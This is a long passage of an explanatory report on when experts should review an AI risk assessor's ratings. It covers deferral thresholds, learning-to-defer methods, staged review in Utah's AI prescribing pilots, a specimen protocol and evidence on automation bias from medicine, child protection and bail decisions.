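2. The model judges the same cases, and each judgement gets a confidence score. To obtain better scores, the researchers ran the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.
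3. Starting with the strictest threshold, a program counts how often the model disagreed with people on the cases above it, and computes a cautious upper estimate of the true disagreement rate. It keeps lowering the threshold for as long as this estimate stays at or below 10%.
4. In use, judgements above the threshold stand. Other cases go to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the case is left for people.

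The guarantee comes from using an upper estimate of the disagreement rate. If the model and the people agree on all 20 cases, that estimate is still about 11%, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 11% would agree on all 20 about one time in ten. Two more agreements bring it just below 10%.

The researchers tested the procedure on summaries of online posts, repeating it 1,000 times with different random samples. It met the 90% target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with its design, which allows one failure in ten. Using GPT-4-turbo's confidence without adjustment met the target in only 42% of runs. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the sample, but without the safety margin, met it in only 47.5%. The procedure achieved its guarantee by having the models judge only 55.7% of the cases and leave the rest.

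The guarantee has limits that matter for risk ratings. It covers the average of the accepted judgements, so a particular one can still be wrong, and it holds only while new cases resemble the sample. It is also a guarantee of agreement with most annotators, who may share a mistake. Because it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, it could hide a run of misses, as GPT-4's 85% agreement did in the Nokia Bell Labs study. A safer version would set a separate threshold for low ratings, using a sample of low ratings.

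### Learning where the expert does better

The cost rule uses one error rate for the expert, but experts are better at some cases than others. A lawyer may be reliable on data protection and weak on medical devices. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate from past cases who is more likely to be right. Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag supplied the first training method that provably leads to the best rule. It works like this:

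1. Collect past cases with a description, the correct answer and the expert's answer.
2. Give the model one extra output. If there are three risk levels, the fourth output is "defer".
3. Train the model to favour the correct level on every case, and to favour "defer" as well on cases that the expert got right.
4. In use, take whichever output scores highest. If that is "defer", the expert decides.

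Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their method learns to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. This is the cost rule when reviews are free and h varies from case to case. The method can also include a charge for the expert's time.

Training both parts together lets the model specialise. Suppose a simple model can't learn both of two groups of cases, and the expert is always right on the larger group. The model should then specialise in the smaller group. If its developers trained it alone and added the expert later, they would fit it to both groups, and it might perform poorly on each.

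Alves and colleagues think this specialisation is a mistake in practice, because when experts are on holiday or overloaded, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle. They therefore train the model and the allocation of cases separately. This seems the better choice for risk assessment, where few people may know a subject. A harder problem is that all these methods need past cases with a correct answer, and in risk assessment the "correct answer" is often just another expert's opinion.

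### Scarce experts, missing facts and tired experts

If one expert is better than everyone else at everything, a rule that looks at each case separately sends every case to that person, regardless of workload. Alves and colleagues built a system that takes working hours into account. One model estimates the chance that the AI would be right about a case, and another estimates this for each member of the team. Training gives more weight to expensive errors. A program then distributes a batch of cases so that the team gets as many right as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests on fraud alerts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The tests used nine simulated fraud analysts, so real teams may gain more or less.

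A limit on the expert's hours also changes the threshold. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove that when the expert can be asked only a fixed number of questions, the best policy is to ask about the cases where this is expected to reduce errors the most. These are not always the cases the AI is least sure about. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of error on one case and the expert 35%, while on another the AI has a 20% chance and the expert 2%. An expert with time for only one should take the second, because reviewing it lowers the chance of error by 18 percentage points instead of 5.

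Pugnana and colleagues also question whether the expert should take over the decision at all. In one of their examples, a model is given a patient's vital signs and a doctor knows the patient's oral history. There are four possible diagnoses, and each source narrows them to two, so the model and the doctor are each right half the time on their own. No rule for passing the case between them improves on that, but the model is always right if it can get the missing fact from the doctor. Missing information can also be the problem in risk ratings. The reviewers in *Atlas of AI Risks* found too little information to settle 14 uses of facial recognition, and asking whoever submitted the case would have helped more than getting another opinion.

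Experts also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues gave the part of their model that decides when to defer a record of the expert's recent successes and failures, so that the model could keep more cases while the expert was doing badly. They tested this on photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest gain could not be distinguished from chance.

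Most of that gain came from the time pattern. Without feedback on whether the expert had been right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. An organisation could probably get much of the benefit from a sensible rota. Since a risk assessment can usually wait until the next morning, it needn't hand a tired expert's cases to the machine. Mou and colleagues warn that handing over these cases reduces human oversight just when the model may be wrong, and that employers could misuse the records to monitor individual workers.

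*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in which the available experts and their skill can change during use. The system receives feedback only on whether the decision-maker it chose was right, so if the AI decides, nobody finds out what the expert would have said. The algorithm therefore chooses at random in a share of cases. Dang and colleagues prove that its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero, but the general bound on that shortfall falls only with the cube root of the number of cases. Halving the bound takes eight times as many cases, which would take a long time in an office that does 300 assessments a year.

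### Which part of a case needs a human?

An organisation can ask the expert about only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They divided the reviewer's job into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of claims and evidence, and had three inexpensive language models score papers on all ten. A language model extracted human scores on the same aspects from people's written reviews. A statistical model then predicted each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from all the AI scores and the human scores on a few aspects.

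The language models judged papers poorly on their own. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected, and its predicted scores were off by 1.87 points on average. Its scores on the ten aspects were more useful, because the statistical model could correct for its tendency to score too high. With those scores alone, the statistical model's error was about 0.70. The error was 0.481 with human scores on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the AI scores plus human scores on only three well-chosen aspects.

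Tan and colleagues choose aspects for human review by multiplying two quantities: how much the aspect matters for the final score, and how much of the human judgement on it the AI scores leave unexplained. A large gap between AI and human scores isn't enough to justify a review, because if a model rates every paper too high but ranks them correctly, simple arithmetic can fix the scores. This is probably why, with two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the researchers' rule did.

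When allowed three aspects, the rule chose rigour, originality and significance for every paper. A fixed checklist would have worked equally well, so the mathematics was mainly useful for deciding what to put on it. This is good news for most organisations, because a checklist is much easier to explain and audit than a rule that changes with every case.

The rule never chose ethics and societal impact at any of the numbers of aspects tested, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed them and they explained almost nothing about the scores. This would be a serious flaw in a risk assessment, since catching rare and severe harms is a large part of its purpose. Tan and colleagues recommend that a human always evaluate such factors, whatever the rule selects. In their data, this added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy.

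The results are probably somewhat inflated, because the human aspect scores came from the same reviews as the scores to be predicted. When the researchers used one reviewer's aspect scores to predict the other reviewers' average score, two aspects recovered 86–94% of the benefit of all ten, down from 92–96%. The study also doesn't show that reviewers would save time, since someone who judges only three aspects of a paper still has to read it.

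### Triggers that need no confidence score

An intervention rule shouldn't depend entirely on probabilities that may be wrong. Some triggers work without them.

The simplest trigger is a list of high-stakes categories that always go to a human. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. In the Nokia Bell Labs study, GPT-4's misses fell in a few subjects, such as critical infrastructure. A list of those subjects would have sent the missed cases to an expert, although it is easy to write such a list after seeing the errors. The person who submits the case should tick the categories on a form, because if the AI assessor does it, one misreading can cause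 errors in both the rating and the decision to send the case to a human.

Novelty is another reason to call an expert. Software can flag cases that look different from those on which the organisation validated the assessor. It can also watch for drift, a gradual change in the whole stream of cases. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such safeguards and found that many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic use. Software that compares case descriptions also can't detect a change in the law, after which a case that looks exactly like one from last year can need a different rating.

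An organisation can easily have two models from different developers rate each case and send an expert the cases where their ratings differ. But models can share mistakes, especially if they learned from similar text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a rating is right than agreement between two independent experts.

Missing evidence should be enough on its own to send a case to a human. If the case description leaves out who will use a product or on whom, the AI assessor should return "not enough information" instead of a rating, and the organisation should never treat that answer as low risk.

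All these triggers respond to signs of trouble, so an organisation also needs to audit cases at random. Tan and colleagues recommend that people fully review a random share of cases, and the results provide new data for adjusting the other triggers.

### Loosening in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

An organisation with a new AI assessor has no track record from which to set thresholds. It can start by sending every case to a human and loosen the rule as results come in. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot of this kind, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. Two older pilots in the state, run by Legion and by a company called Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions and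 also loosen review in stages:

| Pilot | Physician checks before the prescription goes out | Physician checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Every case for the first 100 patients | Every case up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample |
| Doctronic, renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | First 250 renewals in each drug class | About 10%, chosen at random |

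The Doctronic figures come from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary.

Physicians can stop a bad prescription if they check it beforehand, but a later check can only limit the damage. Checking later is tolerable for an acne cream, because the patient can usually stop using it. The early stages also provide little information about uncommon errors. A mistake that affects one patient in 300 has a 28% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and an 81% chance among the first 500.

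Legion's pilot ties each step to results. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so they can disagree on at most four in the first batch and nine in the second. Doctronic counts by drug class, which is also worth copying because AI products vary more than acne patients do. The first 100 products that a company assesses might include only two for critical infrastructure, and good results on the other 98 would be a poor reason to stop reviewing those two.

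Nolla's pilot lasts 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Every party, including the state's licensing division, must approve any change to the protocol in writing, so the rules are hard to relax quietly. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

Critics think the state is moving too fast. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the 14 board members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued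 Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state still added three more AI pilots in October, including Nolla's. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites a broader concern from medical journals that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The board's complaint shows a limit of comparing the AI with physicians on each request. A physician may agree that a renewal is fine on the information given, when the problem is that nobody has examined the patient for a year. Public Citizen's point applies to every scheme that ends in sampling, and sampling is reasonable if full review resumes after bad results. A staged scheme therefore needs rules for increasing review as well as reducing it. For example, a new version of the model should start again at the first stage.

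### A specimen protocol

The protocol below is for a company that uses an AI assessor to sort its own AI products into the AI Act's risk levels. It assumes the company has finished a first stage in which experts reviewed everything. The confidence thresholds come from the bottom row of the cost table, where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The other numbers are starting values, which the company should adjust to its own results.

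In the specimen, a product waits by default until the reviewer answers, which gives the product team a reason to chase the reviewer. This default matters most when experts are overloaded. If unanswered cases went through with the AI assessor's rating, they would skip human review without anyone having decided that they should. The limit for suspension allows for some bad luck. An assessor whose low ratings are wrong 0.8% of the time would produce three or more misses in a batch of 100 about once in 20 batches. Software can enforce part of the suspension rule, since some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed automatically block a model update that fails its safety checks.

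| Line | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Send a case to an expert if it involves a listed subject (such as biometrics, children, employment, policing or critical infrastructure), if a required fact is missing, if two models assign different levels, or if the case resembles nothing in the validation sample. Do the same if a low rating has more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong, or a high rating more than 36%. Add a random 5% of the remaining cases. |
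| 2. Reviewer | Choose an expert in the product's field who doesn't report to the product team. The expert records a rating before opening the AI assessor's. |
| 3. Time limit | Decide within five working days. The clock stops while the product team supplies missing facts. |
| 4. Powers | The expert may confirm, raise or lower the rating, demand more facts, order a full assessment, and hold the release in the meantime. |
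| 5. Log | Record the trigger, the model version, the AI assessor's rating, the expert's blind rating, the final rating, and the fact or legal clause that decided it. |
| 6. Second opinion | If the expert wants to lower the AI assessor's rating, a second expert rates the case blind. If the two disagree, the higher rating stands until a senior adjudicator decides. |
| 7. Default | If nobody answers in time, the release stays on hold and the case goes to a named deputy. |
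| 8. Suspension | Send all cases to experts if an audit finds three misses in a batch of 100 low ratings, or a single banned use with a low rating. Do the same after any change to the model, its instructions or the law, until the AI assessor passes a new validation. Any reviewer may order a suspension. |

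## How well do experts catch an AI assessor's errors, and what helps them?

The specimen protocol works only if the expert notices when the AI assessor is wrong. Researchers have tested many times whether people notice such errors, often with doctors or online volunteers, and the average result is disappointing.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most semi-automated assessments. The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever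 was better (g = −0.23).

People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were the more accurate party (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

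The analysis covers studies from January 2020 to June 2023, which leaves out nearly all research on today's language models. Many of the experiments used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone show no overall effect in either direction.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably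 remain. But almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis and the pattern is the same, so better AI has not solved the problem.

### How review can make a good assessor worse

The cost rule used a single error rate, h, for the expert. But a reviewer who sees the AI's answer has two error rates, one when the AI is right and one when it is wrong. The second rises with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

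*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

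| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall, with 12 of 40 suggestions wrong | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. The suggestions alone were right in 28 of 40 cases (70%). Only the most experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. The others corrected some wrong suggestions but replaced a larger number of right ones.

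The last column comes from a simple condition. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share k of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers. Review then raises accuracy only if

e × k > (1 − e) × s.

For the most experienced radiologists, k was 45.5% and s was 17.7%, so the break-even point is an error rate of 28%. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and they had behaved in the same way, their review would have lowered accuracy from 95% to about 80%. In practice they would probably have overridden such a good system less often, so the loss would be smaller. But the condition explains why adding a person tends to do harm when the AI is the stronger party. It is also an argument for a good intervention rule, because a rule that picks out doubtful cases raises e among the cases that experts see. (The condition counts a miss and a false alarm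 as equally bad.)

Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy to well below what participants achieved without advice.

Some experts trust an AI too little. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard gave 227 radiologists help from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them on one common measure. Their diagnoses didn't improve on average, because they gave the AI's output too little weight. Dratsch's radiologists may have trusted their AI too much partly because its first ten suggestions were all correct. Rajpurkar's team found that the AI's advice helped most when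 the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI decide the cases it is confident about. Clinicians would decide the rest, and would see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

An AI assessor can also get worse overall, for example after a faulty update. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment on this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw.

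The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. This group did no better overall than the group that saw the AI's answer first, and it did worse in the last block (52% correct against 65%).

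In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer meant rejecting its advice. The physicians must therefore have rejected it in at least 58% of cases, yet most of them did not report a decline. At the start, they answered 81% of cases correctly and the AI was wrong in only 10%, so they must have agreed with it in at least 71%. Counting agreements would have shown the rate fall from at least 71% to at most 42%. An organisation that logs every override can therefore discover a failing AI assessor even if none of its reviewers suspects a problem.

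The experiment covered only one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI's failure was also more abrupt than most real failures, which should have made it easier to notice. Neely reports that the researchers call the results initial evidence.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Experts in real jobs sometimes do much better. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child protection hotline staff a tool that scored each reported family from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would later place a child outside the home or that someone would report the child again. The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros instead of the actual data, making some families' scores too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and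 compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

They looked for two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, they act on a wrong flag even though other information contradicts it. In a risk rating, an omission error produces a miss and a commission error produces a false alarm.

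The workers avoided many of the omission errors. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have received the tool's highest-risk label about equally often whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' later decisions support this. Among the investigated families in the 11–15 group, they offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

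False flags were harder to overrule. A supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate a family with the highest-risk label. Workers investigated 57% of the families given that label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Some of the mislabelled families may have been just below the threshold for the label and worth investigating anyway.

Workers took the tool into account, so any resistance to its errors did not come from ignoring it. Among families whose correct score called for the highest-risk label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. A real weakness of the study is that it defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, and even the correct score can misjudge a family.

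De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. The workers heard the call itself and could open the county's records, which still held correct versions of the missing data. They had also learned to do the job without a score. New staff who have only worked with a score might not have the same habits.

### A trial with 4,681 children

The hotline study shows that experts resisted bad scores, but not whether families were better off. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in Colorado, addresses that question. It followed 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.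 They looked at the score in at least 73% of those cases.

Over the following months, children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries than the others. That estimate is somewhat uncertain (p = 0.07), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect also improved (p = 0.046). The teams did no more investigations than before, but they chose better which cases to investigate. Investigators found injuries nearly twice as often among the children they visited.

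The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The score summarised a family's history with the authorities and contained nothing about the new allegation. Judging by their notes, the teams seem to have spent less effort piecing together that history and more on what had changed, who had custody and the other children in the home. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with doubt recorded in the notes.

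The law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the estimated harm was no lower than with the teams using the score. Assuming an investigation had realistic benefits, the harm was slightly higher, although the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore somewhat supports the idea that people using a score can do better than either people or the score alone.

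### Judges who override

American judges deciding whether to release someone before trial often see a computed risk score with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the recommendation in some of 1,891 cases. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The decisions were still better than the recommendations alone, which would have led to cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

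This trial also shows that an agreement rate can overstate how much a reviewer relies on the AI. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge could see it and 69.9% of cases where the judge couldn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Organisations that want to measure how strongly an AI assessor sways their reviewers need a similar comparison, including some cases where reviewers see no rating.

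A larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), compared each judge in a large city on the American east coast with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rates separates skill from strictness, since a judge who merely prefers to release more people would do no worse than the algorithm. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). For 90% of judges, the overrides made decisions worse, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

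The remaining 10%, only about six of the 62 judges in the study, beat the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants whose records looked similar, but they used additional information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to factors such as mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when they heard that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate then fell for some time, by as much as 12 percentage points.

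Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, however, judges who departed from a sentencing tool spared many young people longer sentences.

### Why the field and the laboratory disagree

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, whereas the mammogram and heart-sound experiments found a great deal of over-reliance among doctors. The kind of question may partly explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a correct answer, while most research on distrust of algorithms concerns forecasts of behaviour, where everyone is often wrong. If that pattern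 carries over to AI risks, which no study here has tested, reviewers will be too ready to accept a legal classification and to dismiss an estimated probability of harm.

The other likely reason is that these experts had information the AI lacked. The hotline workers had heard the call, and the Colorado teams knew the new allegation, which the score left out. In a typical laboratory experiment, the person and the AI look at the same image or text, so the person has little to add if the AI reads it better. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved decisions on average only if the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. Extra information isn't enough by itself, though, since 90% of the judges misused theirs.

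This is a problem for many AI risk assessments. As in the laboratory studies, the reviewer often gets the same product description as the AI assessor, plus the assessor's rating. An organisation could give the reviewer more information by having them talk to the product team, try the product or read complaints about earlier versions. It could also deliberately give the assessor and the reviewer different information. The Colorado agency limited its score to family history, partly to show workers that their own diligence still mattered, and Grimon and Mills think this may have contributed to the result.

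### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to a view before seeing the AI's should be harder to sway. In support, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which users often followed wrong AI suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first, and the group that did so performed worse when the AI failed completely.

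The mismatched sounds and images in the last block may explain that poor result. Physicians who had to commit first were working from corrupted evidence, and once they had formed a wrong view, a wrong answer from the AI could only confirm it. A more basic limit is that someone who judges first can still switch to the AI's answer after seeing it, so the final decision is no longer blind.

The specimen protocol also asks experts to record their own rating before seeing the AI assessor's. Given the heart-sound result, this probably won't make the final decisions more accurate. The step is still worth keeping because it shows how often experts and the AI assessor disagree before either has influenced the other, and how often experts then change their minds. The same comparison made the Dane County trial so informative. If a second person settles the disagreements, they also stay visible when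 a reviewer changes their mind.

### AI as a second check

Another option is for the AI to look for mistakes only after the expert has finished the assessment. Kraft and colleagues tested this with eight professionals who analyse sleep recordings. The professionals marked arousals, which are brief disturbances visible in the brain's electrical activity. They worked without AI, with AI suggestions from the start, or with the AI as a quality check afterwards. In some rounds the AI gave only suggestions, and in others it also showed its confidence and the parts of the signal that had influenced it.

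The professionals did better with every form of AI help than without it. The AI that showed its confidence and evidence worked best as a later check, when their accuracy on individual arousals was about 30% higher than with suggestions that showed neither. Checking afterwards also gave better total counts, which matter most for the diagnosis, but it took longer, and most participants preferred to have the suggestions from the start.

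The study had only eight participants, so a few unusual people could have shifted the averages. The researchers also judged answers mainly against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so following the AI automatically moved participants closer to the "right" answers.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies that seems to conflict with this finding. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. The two findings may be compatible, because the sleep professionals used the AI's comments to revisit their own work, whereas someone who receives a finished case has not done that work.

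Marking arousals is like searching a long document for hazards, where it is hard to notice what the AI's list has missed. The sleep study suggests that for such tasks, having the expert write a list first and then use the AI's list to fill the gaps is worth the extra time. There is less reason to expect a gain for a single rating of high or low risk, and the heart-sound experiment, which asked for a single classification, found none. The heart-sound AI was also failing, while the sleep AI was good, so changing the order may help experts use good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

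### Explanations

In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference. But in their 2026 analysis, they found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained itself. The AI in the newer studies could write its reasons in plain language, which may be easier to use than, say, a map of important pixels. The researchers call such comparisons exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

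People who do better with an AI's help than without it aren't necessarily catching more of its errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their average accuracy, even if it also persuades them to accept wrong answers. Kraft and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations made errors harder to detect. They also cite Prinster and colleagues, whose radiologists did better when the AI pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with typical examples. The hotline workers had no explanation for the tool's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or convinced the workers that they didn't need to open the records.

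The most useful explanation for a risk rating is probably one the reviewer can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If the explanation quotes the case file next to the relevant legal clause, the reviewer can confirm or reject the reasoning in a minute. Three fluent paragraphs about the balance of risks take longer to check, and a language model can write them equally well for the wrong rating.

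### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether they see the AI's answer. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 45.5% of the images where the AI's suggestion was wrong. If two of them had reviewed each of these images and erred independently, at least one would have been correct about 70% of the time. One expert who never saw the suggestion could match the pair by being right 70% of the time. The pair would probably do worse than 70%, because the same wrong suggestion misleads both.

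An organisation that can afford two experts per case should therefore keep at least one of them blind. It also needs to act on disagreements, because a correct second opinion changes nothing if the first reviewer's view prevails by default.

Experts can also discuss a case together instead of reviewing it separately. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, and Grimon and Mills believe this helped, citing other research in which groups used AI better and more fairly than individuals. They couldn't compare teams with individuals in their own data, because every case went to a team. Larger teams showed greater gains in fairness on some measures but no detectable difference in children's health.

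### Planted errors

Neely proposes that any company relying on human oversight should plant known errors among the cases its reviewers see and count how many they catch. The mammogram experiment was in effect such a test, and it revealed a problem that the radiologists' good results on the other images would have hidden.

The planted errors have to be realistic, unlike the absurd label used in the Nokia Bell Labs study. If an AI assessor's known errors are misses, the planted cases should be plausible products rated one level too low. The test should also include correct ratings, because a reviewer who changes everything would catch every planted error. With both, an organisation can estimate k and s for its own staff and work out whether their review improves the ratings.

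Planting errors is clearly a workable way to measure how well reviewers catch them. It is less certain that it also keeps reviewers alert, since none of these studies compares reviewers who expect planted errors with reviewers who don't. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases have more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who sees one in 200, so a test with many planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. Someone also has to remove the planted ratings before anyone acts on them.

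### Time, and the authority to reject

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mostly indirect. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise found more over-reliance when people were under time pressure or the task was complex. In Colorado, the score helped most in cases the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those cases were also harder, so the extra time may not be why the score helped more. Time also helps little when a reviewer has nothing further to examine. The hotline workers could use their time to examine the call and the records.

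According to Duke Health's *Comment*, researchers at Duke University's health system and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam argue in a commentary that meaningful oversight requires time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The commentary does not test this claim, but there is some evidence on authority.

Small changes in procedure can shift decisions without anyone losing formal power. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes research on bail decisions in which judges changed their behaviour after a recommendation was added to the risk prediction, although the predictions had not changed. A judge who departs from an official recommendation may expect to be blamed if something goes wrong. A company that wants independent reviewers could show them the facts and the probability but not the proposed decision.

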